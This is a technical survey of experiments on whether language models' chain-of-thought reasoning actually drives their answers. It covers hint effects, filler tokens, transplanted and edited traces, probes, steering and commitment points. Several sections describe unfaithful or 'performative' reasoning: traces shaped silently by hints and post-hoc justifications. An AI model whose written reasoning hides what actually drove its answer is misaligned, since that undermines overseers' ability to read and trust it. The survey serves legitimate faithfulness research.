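Indirect effect = average of p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

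To measure the direct effect, an experimenter adds the hint to the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter removes the hint but keeps the reasoning the model wrote with it. An experimenter can paste any reasoning after any prompt, although the model may react oddly to reasoning that doesn't fit. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on people, because they can't hear a hint and then think exactly what they would have thought without it.

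With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three question sets. Its size relative to the direct effect varied. In Gemma-3-4B, the direct effect was larger on two of the sets, while in Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two. A hint hidden in the question's metadata mostly worked directly, and one conveyed by black squares next to the answers mostly worked through the trace. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model with thinking on, the traces written after the metadata hint even made the hinted answer less likely. (The model that checked for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of these traces did mention it. That weakens the claim about silent influence, but not the evidence that the traces carried part of the effect.)

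The same analysis works for a reasoning instruction. The direct wording replaces the original question, the reasoning wording replaces the hinted one, and "no trace" replaces the original trace. With the readout fixed, the direct effect is the wording effect defined above. The indirect effect, Y(0,1,0) − Y(0,0,0), is the effect of adding a trace under the direct wording.

Zaman and Srivastava measure both effects from the same unhinted baseline, so the two may not add up to the total. The total is larger than their sum if a hint and the trace it produces reinforce each other, and smaller if either alone is enough to settle the answer. The trace effect in the three-part sum avoids this gap because it starts from Y(1,0,0), where the reasoning wording is already in place. Measuring the gap is still useful because it shows whether the trace's effect depends on the wording.

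### Nine wordings around the same reasoning

Carlon and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving Qwen3-14B 500 MMLU-Pro questions in thinking mode, under an ordinary prompt and eight versions with an added instruction. The model answered each question eight times under each of the nine prompts, with the same random seeds throughout, which produced 36,000 traces. They then cut the traces at 512 tokens. If a trace had already finished, they kept its written answer. Otherwise, they forced the model to answer at the cutoff.

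One instruction gave a token limit, told the model to choose a strategy to suit it, and asked for only the final answer at the end. Other versions separated these elements. One kept only the number, another mentioned a limited budget without a number, and a third stated exactly when the reasoning would stop. The concise instruction was "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." A control version included a number but told the model not to treat it as a token budget.

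| Instruction added | Median trace, in tokens | Accuracy at 512 tokens | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 59.7% | – |
| Limit of 512, with strategy advice | 900 | 60.1% | +0.4 (−1.2 to 2.0) |
| Limit of 2,048, with strategy advice | 921 | 60.5% | +0.8 (−0.8 to 2.4) |
| Notice of a stop at 512 | 857 | 61.3% | +1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) |
| Notice of a stop at 2,048 | 900 | 60.7% | +1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) |
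| Limited budget, no number | 874 | 60.1% | +0.4 (−1.2 to 2.0) |
| Limit of 512, number only | 924 | 60.9% | +1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) |
| Concise reasoning, early answer | 679 | 63.5% | +3.8 (2.1 to 5.6) |
| Irrelevant number | 1,020 | 60.0% | +0.3 (−1.2 to 1.8) |

Only the concise instruction clearly improved accuracy. Its advantage holds after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it beat the stop notice at 512 tokens by 2.3 points when the two were compared directly. The irrelevant number had almost no effect on accuracy, so the gain probably doesn't come from just adding a sentence to the prompt. Announcing the true stopping point was no better than announcing a false one.

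The concise instruction could have helped because it changed the traces or because it was still visible when the model answered. To separate these effects, Carlon and colleagues took the traces written under each instruction and replayed them, token for token, after the ordinary prompt. The concise traces still gave an advantage of 3.1 points (1.5 to 4.8). This is an indirect effect in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, because only the trace differs between the two conditions. Most of the 3.8 points therefore came through the traces. The remaining 0.7 points isn't a clean measure of the direct effect, because it is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate and because the replay also replaced the written answers of finished traces with forced ones.

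The concise traces were better partly because more of them had finished. By 512 tokens, the model had finished reasoning and answered correctly 31.9% of the time with the concise prompt, compared with 18.2% with the ordinary one. When neither trace had finished, the concise one still led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points more often after the replay. With the cut at 2,048 tokens, the overall advantage shrank to 1.0 point and was no longer clearly different from zero.

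Estimates of small wording effects can be unreliable, even when their intervals exclude zero. In an earlier experiment with three traces per question, the instruction with a limit of 512 and strategy advice seemed to raise accuracy by 2.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. In the larger experiment, which used eight traces for each of the same 500 questions, the estimate was only 0.4 points.

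All nine conditions included reasoning, so the experiment measures how wording changes the traces and the answers that follow, but not how it changes answers given without a trace. The questions also had correct answers. There is no obvious reason for an instruction to be quick to favour one exam answer over another, but it could favour the default option in a medical decision or the first impression of a job applicant. Similar experiments on choices without a correct answer would be more informative about those cases.

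### When the baseline already contains reasoning

Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported in 2025 that many recent models reason step by step even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Asking these models to do so changed little. Because they reasoned in both conditions, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the extra wording and doesn't show that reasoning has no effect.

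The choice of baseline can therefore determine the result. A reasoning instruction may appear useless compared with a prompt that doesn't say how to answer, but very effective compared with "answer directly", because the direct wording suppresses reasoning that the model would otherwise have written. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to add a sentence to a working prompt, while the second comes closer to measuring what the reasoning contributes.

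Asking for a direct answer doesn't guarantee one. When He and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for answers "directly without explanations", its replies to math problems averaged 17 tokens, with a standard deviation of 34. A bare number takes only a few tokens, so some replies must have been much longer and probably included working. On multiple-choice science questions, the same request produced replies of about two tokens with no measurable variation. The same wording can therefore provide a baseline without reasoning on one task but not on another. Counting the tokens before the answer is a quick way to check.

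### The same prompt, but different amounts of reasoning

Using a thinking mode removes the wording confound if the experimenter leaves the prompt unchanged. However, turning the mode on doesn't determine how much a model will write. In Madur's study of moral verdicts, average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 in Qwen3.5-397B, so a difference between models could reflect the amount of reasoning as much as how the models respond to it. Token counts are also only roughly comparable across providers, because each model family divides text into tokens differently.

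The length of the reasoning also varies within a single model. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-14B's median trace was 1,094 tokens on MMLU-Pro and about 4,490 on GPQA Diamond. If thinking changed more answers on one benchmark than on the other, the cause could be the subject matter or the fourfold difference in length.

Traces of equal length can be at different stages of reasoning, so cutting them all at the same length doesn't fully solve the problem. Carlon and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which can reason at low, medium or high effort. They let a model finish at low or medium effort, then cut its high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. Answers from the finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, even though high effort can be more accurate when the model has time to finish. When they cut every trace at 512 tokens, most of the advantage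 of lower effort came from questions where the lower-effort trace had finished and the high-effort trace had not. When neither had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent.

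## Does the content of the reasoning matter, or only the extra text?

A trace effect shows that adding a trace changed the model's choices, but the model may not have acted on the reasoning in it. A trace also adds several hundred or several thousand tokens, and in many models it fills a specially marked block. Either property could change an answer regardless of what the text means. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters replace the trace with text that shares only some of its properties, such as a row of dots or the reasoning from another question.

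### Content, computation and mode

If the content of the reasoning matters, the model's choice depends on the facts, intermediate results and considerations it has written. For example, a model that has just written that a job candidate is overqualified would be more likely to reject the candidate.

The computation explanation is that extra tokens, even meaningless ones, let the network do more work before the answer is due, because it does a fixed amount of work per token. But meaningless tokens offer less than real reasoning, because information can only move up through a fixed number of layers within a forward pass. Filler therefore lets the network do more work in parallel, but not a longer sequence of steps. A written intermediate result avoids this limit because it goes back in at the bottom layer.

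The mode explanation applies best to models such as Qwen3, which were trained on responses with and without reasoning. Such a model may have learned to answer differently in the two cases. A filled reasoning block would then make it answer as it does after reasoning, whatever the block contains.

| Replacement for the trace | If content matters | If computation matters | If mode matters |
|---|---|---|---|
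| Filler of the same length | The trace effect disappears | Some of it remains | It remains, if filler is enough to trigger the mode |
| Another question's trace | The choice follows that trace, or gets worse | Some of it remains | It remains |
| The first half of the trace | The result depends on what that half contains | The effect shrinks | It remains |
| The same trace with one statement edited | The choice can change with the edit | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

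Testing filler of only one length cannot show whether the extra text works by allowing more computation or by switching the model into a different mode, because some of the effect should remain in either case. Varying the length helps, because more filler should allow more computation, whereas a few tokens might be enough to switch the mode.

### Filler in place of reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of filler text in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a chat model with 175 billion parameters and replaced its reasoning with rows of dots. These ranged from no dots to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning traces for the same question. Accuracy did not rise at any length, and it fell slightly on some tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Real reasoning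 had raised accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, including by 15 points on algebra problems, so extra tokens alone could not explain the gain for this model.

Some newer models do benefit from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including lists of animals, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers. The models had to answer immediately after the filler. The prompt contained up to ten worked examples, each with the same filler between question and answer. The table compares accuracy without filler to accuracy with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, using ten examples in both cases.

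| Model | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations | Multiplication of 4-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the least reliable figure. Its provider does not let users insert text at the start of the model's turn, so the model had to write the filler itself. Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have skewed which replies they could count. The gains of about 10 points for Opus 4.5 don't have this problem and are far outside the margin of error.

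Testing only one kind of filler can be misleading. Counting had no effect on Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy, but other fillers raised it when the prompt included ten examples. The fillers that lowered accuracy most without examples raised it most with them. Every filler helped this model on a task that involved counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped on nested arithmetic.

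The gains may also not come from extra computation, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that they do. On the variable-counting task, a simple classifier could predict the correct answer from Qwen3-235B's internal state across the filler, more accurately with animal names than with no filler. This suggests that the model was processing the question there, although it may not have used the result. But on multiplication without examples, the gain remained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. The filler could not have helped by computing the answer, so it must have changed something else, such as how the model distributed its attention over the prompt.

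Filler can also disrupt a model. Qwen3.5-397B answered about 91% of the multiplication problems correctly without filler. After a list of animals, fruits or colours, its accuracy fell to nearly zero because it wrote at length instead of giving short answers. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this loss of answer format from a need for meaningful reasoning, but measuring the valid-option mass would reveal it. An empty reasoning block is a useful second baseline, since filler that does worse than an empty block is harming performance as well as failing to replace the reasoning.

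All these tasks have correct answers. To test filler on a moral dilemma or a choice between investments, an experimenter would have to check whether several fillers all shift the choice in the same direction.

### Half a trace against neutral filler

Thinking made Qwen3-8B much less likely to speak in a group conversation. Mendi and Bent tested how much of its behaviour depended on the content of its reasoning traces. They used the model's decision after each full trace as the reference, then had it decide again with only the first half of the trace, and again with neutral filler of matching length.

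Cutting the second half of the trace changed 27.7% of the decisions, and the filler changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, and Qwen3-8B almost always speaks when thinking is off. Mendi and Bent conclude that disrupting the format of the reasoning is enough to push the model back towards its behaviour without thinking. Without the filler condition, the effect of this disruption would look like evidence that more than a quarter of the decisions depended on what the model wrote in the second half.

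The 12.6-point gap between the two conditions is evidence that content matters too. Decisions matched those made with the full trace more often after half of the real trace than after filler. The gap is far too large to be chance, and extra computation can't explain it, because the filler was at least as long as the half trace.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B spoke at about 25% of moments with thinking and 99% without, so thinking reduced speaking by about 74 points. If the filler test used similar moments and every change was towards speaking, the model spoke at about 53% of moments after half a trace and 65% after filler. Half a trace would then preserve roughly 46 points of the reduction, and filler 34. On these assumptions, a little under half of the reduction needs no relevant content. This result fits the mode explanation better than any result from the filler tests on arithmetic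 does.

This reading depends on what the filler replaced. Mendi and Bent say in one place that it replaced the whole trace, and in another that it replaced only the half they removed. If it replaced only the removed half, both conditions contained the same real reasoning. The extra changes would then come from the filler disturbing the model, and the gap would not measure the value of the first half's content.

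The gap was also unstable across training runs. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B further with a reward for correct decisions, using three random seeds. The gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. In the run with the negative gap, the model kept its decision more often when given filler than when given half of its own reasoning.

### Reasoning from another question

Dots and neutral sentences don't look like reasoning, so they are a weak test of the mode explanation. A trace written for a different question is a stronger test, because it is fluent and has the usual form of a reasoning trace. Carlon and colleagues used such traces on their two exams, along with two kinds of scrambled text. They cut the model's own trace at a set length, replaced it with text of the same length, and read the forced answer.

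| Text before the forced answer | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens in random order | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens from the vocabulary | 39% | 31% |
| A trace from another question | 34% | 21% |

Replacing the model's own trace with another question's trace lowered accuracy by about 18 points in both models. This gave the lowest accuracy of any condition, lower than with random tokens. If length or the presence of reasoning produced the benefit, the other question's trace should have preserved it.

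That result also means that 18 points overstates how much the model's own reasoning helped, because part of the difference is harm from the other trace. That trace may have contained an answer letter that was right for its own question but wrong for this one, since Carlon and colleagues did not remove stated answers from the traces. Compared with random tokens, the model's own trace helped by about 13 points for Qwen3-14B and 8 for gpt-oss-20b. But random tokens aren't neutral either, and we can't tell whether they helped or hurt without an empty block in the same comparison.

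Shuffled traces did slightly better than random tokens, by 4 and 2 points. Some information evidently survives shuffling, perhaps because key terms and option letters are still there.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, included the empty block. Two models had to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system and leave locked ones alone. Sometimes a message said that a file's lock had flipped, without giving the new state, so the model had to work it out from the history. The researchers saved 400 prompts per model from the middle of these episodes and filled the reasoning block in different ways. The table shows how many of each model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks.

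| Contents of the reasoning block | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's own trace | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Nothing, then an accurate table of every file's state | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

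Dots made almost no difference to the violation rate in either model, which counts against the computation explanation on this task. Reasoning from another episode did not lower the rate either, although it has the right form, so the mode explanation fares no better. (Both models attempted fewer moves after another episode's reasoning, and the number of violations by Qwen3-8B hardly changed.)

The most informative replacement for the models' reasoning is the accurate table, which gave them the facts they would otherwise have had to work out. They still broke the rule far more often than after their own reasoning, often by moving files that the table listed as locked. The content that matters therefore seems to include both the facts and the step from the facts to the action.

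These two studies provide much stronger evidence that the content of the reasoning matters than the experiment on group conversations does, possibly because they test a different type of decision. Getting an exam question or a file's state right requires specific information that a general habit can't supply. Deciding whether to speak depends partly on how ready the model is to act, and a habit that comes with thinking mode could change that readiness equally at every moment.

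### Transplanted and edited traces

When a foreign trace lowers accuracy, the model may be following the trace or may be confused by it. An experimenter can tell which by using a trace that led to a specific different answer and checking whether the model gives that answer.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how gpt-oss-20b answered when given reasoning from a different decision. The model moved through a text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of a reasoning trace from another that had ended in a different move. They made 396 mismatched pairs, cutting the traces after about 10%, 50% or 90% of their length, and recorded the model's forced answer.

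With the late cut, the model's top choice was the foreign trace's move in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs, where the prompt and the trace led to the same move. The controls show that cutting a trace and forcing an answer doesn't by itself disrupt the choice. The 30-point difference suggests that the prompt still influenced the choice when it conflicted with the trace, though not much. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced move in only 5.8% of cases.

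The early cuts are harder to interpret. The foreign trace's move had an average probability of about 60% or more at every cut, but when gpt-oss-20b reasoned under the correct prompt, its eventual move averaged only 35% during the first tenth of the trace. So the mismatched pairs may not be typical of the model's decisions.

This kind of transplant replaces the facts, the reasoning and the conclusion together. In the grid task, the model often begins a trace by working out where things are, so it may have accepted the transplanted trace's account of where it was and then chosen a sensible move from there. Mouseli and Moayedi narrowed the difference by using pairs of histories that were identical except for one file's initial lock state. They had the model reason about each version, then swapped the two traces.

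The models acted on the reasoning trace they were given even when the prompt contradicted it. With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the trace written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, almost the same as the 45 and 41 pairs in which they moved the file when it was unlocked. With the trace fixed, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

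In a second set of pairs, the file's lock flipped once before the decision. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped trace, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 after its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 after its own reasoning. A model that is strongly affected by a swapped trace in one situation may not be in a slightly harder one.

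Mouseli and Moayedi also made a much smaller change, editing only the statements about the lock in the model's own trace. The edit shifted the models' answers to a direct question about the lock, but it changed the move in only one pair. The models may have taken their action from the plan later in the trace, which the edit left intact. Or they may have discounted the edited statement because it conflicted with the rest of the trace. So a statement may have had an influence when the model first wrote the trace, even if editing it afterward has no effect.

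Lanham and colleagues avoided the clash by letting the model continue after the edit. They inserted a mistake into one sentence, discarded everything after it and had the model write the rest again. In one algebra problem, the correct trace multiplies 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The error affected the answer, as the content explanation predicts. But a model that rewrites its reasoning may reach a different answer anyway, particularly when no answer is correct. The matched control is to discard the same sentences without inserting a mistake and measure how often the answer changes.

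### Copying an answer from the trace

Many traces state the answer before the experimenter asks for it. A model can then answer by repeating that statement, without using the steps that led to it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how much this can distort experiments that corrupt parts of a trace to find out which parts matter.

Garcia gave models math problems from GSM8K together with the benchmark's worked solutions, which usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia then corrupted the last third of the solutions by increasing numbers by one and swapping words such as "plus" and "minus". This lowered the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The larger drop came mostly from the model repeating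 a corrupted answer, such as 25 instead of 24, rather than from errors in the reasoning steps.

On a separate set of 60 problems, corrupting the first third of the solution lowered the score by 77 points. These solutions give the relevant quantities at the start and never restate the answer at the end. The part of a solution that appears to matter can therefore depend on where its author put the information.

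Garcia also placed a wrong answer after entirely correct reasoning. Models with about 7 billion parameters scored at or near zero, mostly because they repeated the wrong answer. Larger models repeated it less often, with Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) doing so 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%. This may not hold for preferences. A capable model can check a sum and notice that the last line doesn't follow, but "so I would take the safer investment" can follow from almost any balanced discussion of two investments. The models were also reading finished solutions that someone else had written, so the results don't show that a model ignores its own steps while writing them.

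Garcia recommends three checks for any corruption study:

- Ask the question without a trace. If the model does just as well, its resistance to a corrupted trace shows only that it didn't need one.
- Record whether the traces state the answer, and where.
- Corrupt every part of the trace in turn, and not just the part that seems important.

In a study of choices, the simplest additional control is to delete the sentences that state a preference and measure the forced answer again. The reverse test is to add a conclusion for the other option. Okcu and colleagues did this by adding one sentence asserting that the model's second-choice move was correct, in 201 cases where the model eventually made a different move. When the eventual move had a probability below 70%, the sentence switched the forced answer to the second choice every time. When the probability was 95% or more, it still did so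 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the forced answer in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from naming a move rather than from the interruption.

Copying cannot explain everything in that experiment, though. Okcu and colleagues repeated their main analysis using only the parts of each trace before the model first mentioned a move as a candidate. The probability of the eventual move still rose from 35% early in the trace to 92% near the end. But the model can indicate a move without naming it, for example by writing that the key is directly above.

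If a model ends its reasoning with "I will keep my points" and then outputs the matching letter, the reasoning trace determined the letter, even if the model only copied its conclusion. Deleting that last line separates forming the conclusion from reading it, but does not show whether the earlier steps produced the conclusion or only led up to one the model would have reached anyway.

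## Has the model chosen before it starts to reason?

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to reason, its written reasoning may only justify that answer, and a forced answer taken straight after the prompt should give the same result. Researchers have tested this by trying to predict the final answer from the network's internal state before any reasoning appears. They can do so almost perfectly on some tasks, such as judging whether an action is socially acceptable, but barely on others. Even a predictable answer can change once the model starts to write.

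### Finding an answer inside the network

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get one score. To build a probe for a yes-or-no choice, an experimenter runs the model on several hundred questions, saves the activations at the last token before the trace, and lets the model finish. The eventual answers serve as labels. One method takes the average activations for each answer and uses the difference as the weights:

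w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question scores high if its activations point in the direction of w. The usual measure of success is AUC, which is the same as the AUROC used in the experiment on group conversations. It measures how reliably the score ranks questions the model eventually answers "yes" above those it eventually answers "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe's AUC differs from the percentage of answers it predicts correctly. If the two answers are equally common and the scores for each follow normal curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 82% correct predictions, and an AUC of 0.66 to about 62%.

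### Answers that a probe can predict

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built such probes for five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks. One task asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone, and another asked whether a conclusion follows from the stated order of three objects.

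Cox and colleagues also tested how much the answers depended on the trace. They took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced each trace with either "..." or a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC before the trace | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, misleading trace |
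|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Socially acceptable actions | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.910 | +9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

The answer was most predictable on the two tasks where reasoning hardly changed average accuracy. On anachronisms, the probe for Gemma 2 2B reached 0.997 even though the model got only 77% of the questions right. A probe that tracked the correct answers would have been much worse at predicting the model's answers, so this one was evidently detecting which answer the model leaned toward, even when that answer was wrong.

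A probe may predict the answer poorly even when the model already has one. On logical deduction, removing the reasoning trace changed only 6% of answers, about the same as on anachronisms. The probe uses one direction in one layer at one token, while a model that has to answer can use all its layers and a few more tokens. The 6% may be too low, though, because it covers only correct responses and the prompt still contained four worked examples with reasoning.

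Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decided whether to call a software tool or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then became almost perfect by its end. Early and late predictions agreed on more than 80% of examples.

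A probe can also score well before the trace because the wording of the question makes the answer predictable. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a reader can guess from the wording alone that the model won't call a tool. Mendi and Bent controlled for this in their experiment on when to join a group conversation by training a second classifier on only the words of the conversation. It reached an AUC of 0.631, compared with 0.664 for the probe on Qwen3-8B's activations before reasoning, and the gap is no larger than the uncertainty in either figure. Neither of the two studies with high early AUCs includes a text-only comparison in its main results, so some of their probes' success may come from the wording of the questions.

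Mendi and Bent's probe reached 0.976 after Qwen3-8B had reasoned. The decision therefore seems to form during the trace, although by the end the probe may only be detecting a conclusion the model just wrote. The result from before the trace also depends on the input. It comes from three-line contexts, whereas in full conversations the activations before the trace did contain a modest signal beyond the text.

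The result was very different for the version of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent had fine-tuned to decide immediately. Its probe reached 0.997 before any reasoning, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. This is a useful check that the method can find a decision when there is one. But the decision was the next token, so the model had to have it ready, and the high score isn't evidence of an unusually early choice.

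### Changing the choice by steering

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Suppose a model tends to say yes to short questions because they happen to be easier. A probe that detected question length would predict the answers, but altering the model's internal record of the length would not change those answers.

Activation steering tests whether the information matters. The experimenter adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs:

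h′ = h + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. A good experiment also adds an unrelated direction of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

In their grid-world task, Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well how decided gpt-oss-20b was between moves from the last 12 reasoning tokens before a forced answer, but they could not control its choice by adding a direction associated with a particular move. Doing so switched the model to that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction did. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for true-or-false answers, where a feature's alignment with a probe did not predict how much removing the feature would change the model's behaviour.

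Steering worked better for Cox and colleagues. In all five chat models and on all four tasks, steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along an unrelated direction. But they added the direction at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so it may have pushed the model directly towards one answer word. They argue that it also affected the reasoning, because many steered traces contained an invented premise that supported the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player.

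The steered traces are weaker evidence than that example suggests. In a random sample of 200, a second model classified 47 as valid arguments from a false premise and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Much of the steered reasoning was therefore illogical. Steering also had a negligible effect on gpt-oss-20b, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9.

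Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows their results with thinking on at the strongest steering setting. Each figure is based on 100 decisions. The benchmarks are NVIDIA's When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

| Model and benchmark | Call changed to no call | No call changed to call |
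|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the direction for tool use clearly affects the choice. It's less clear that this direction works by changing a decision the model has already made, because Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated it from activations before the trace but added it throughout the prompt and the trace.

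With thinking off, the same steering strength flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. If steering only replaced an early decision, it is not obvious why a reasoning trace would make it more effective. A trace gives the added direction hundreds more tokens to influence. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the model had only a volume control. When steered, it gradually reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Steering only at the last prompt token would be a better test of an early choice.

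### Following the choice along the trace

Prefix probes avoid some of these problems because they use the model's own answers. Cutting a trace at enough points also locates the commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes.

Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning traces for 1,276 of gpt-oss-20b's moves at up to 80 points each and measured the probability of each possible move at every cut. Before any reasoning, the model's eventual move had an average probability of only 34%, compared with 25% for an even split between the four moves. The preferred move then changed six times on average before it settled. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace. It came earlier in the shortest quarter of traces (32%) and later in the longest quarter (60%).

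Commitment in this sense doesn't require much confidence, because a move with a probability of 40% can stay ahead of three weaker ones for the rest of the trace. The point after which the eventual move's probability stayed above 80% came later, at a median of 65% of the way through the trace.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a more sudden change in three models working on math, logic and science questions. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and defined the boundary as the sentence that raised its confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b's math traces, that sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential sentence. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the benchmark, but often only 13% to 23% of the way through gemma-4-26B's.

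The text after the boundary had much less influence on the answer. On problems from AIME, a math competition, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in one part of gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer changed in 39% of runs when the altered part came before the boundary and in 5% when it came after. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because altering the later part left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to use. When they altered half the numbers in the later part, 28% of answers changed, so the model still made some use of that text.

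In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would answer with what their reasoning traces had revealed so far. They used probes and forced answers to find what each model would answer. To find what the trace had revealed, they instructed a second model to read the unfinished trace and report whether it pointed to an answer, without solving the question itself.

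On MMLU, where many questions only require recall, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the second model could identify the answer only later. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning between these two points performative. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Model size also mattered on MMLU, where a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early but started near chance for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

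Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model family affected the commitment point more than task difficulty did. The two results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace for questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers, so removing them would hide much of the effect of difficulty.

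Reasoning traces often continue after the answer has settled. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer was already prominent in the model's activations and whether the trace had stated it. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% were steps where the trace continued with almost no change in the activations' support for the answer. This method needs a known correct answer. For choices without one, an approach like the one in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) is more suitable because it tracks whichever answer the model eventually gives.

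Probes inside a trace can also make a decision look later or earlier than it was. Mendi and Bent's probe stayed close to the text-only baseline for the first three quarters of the trace and rose only at the end. That may be partly due to the probe, since Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance along the trace, while probes that pooled many tokens worked. Conversely, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before the trace mentions an option may detect the upcoming mention rather than a decision.

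### When an immediate answer is enough

On some tasks, an immediate answer would rarely differ from a reasoned one. Removing the reasoning trace changed only 1% of the answers about socially acceptable actions. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the probe's confidence in the eventual answer was at least 90% at every step. For most of those questions, a forced answer would probably have been the same. Madur also found that thinking changed few moral verdicts.

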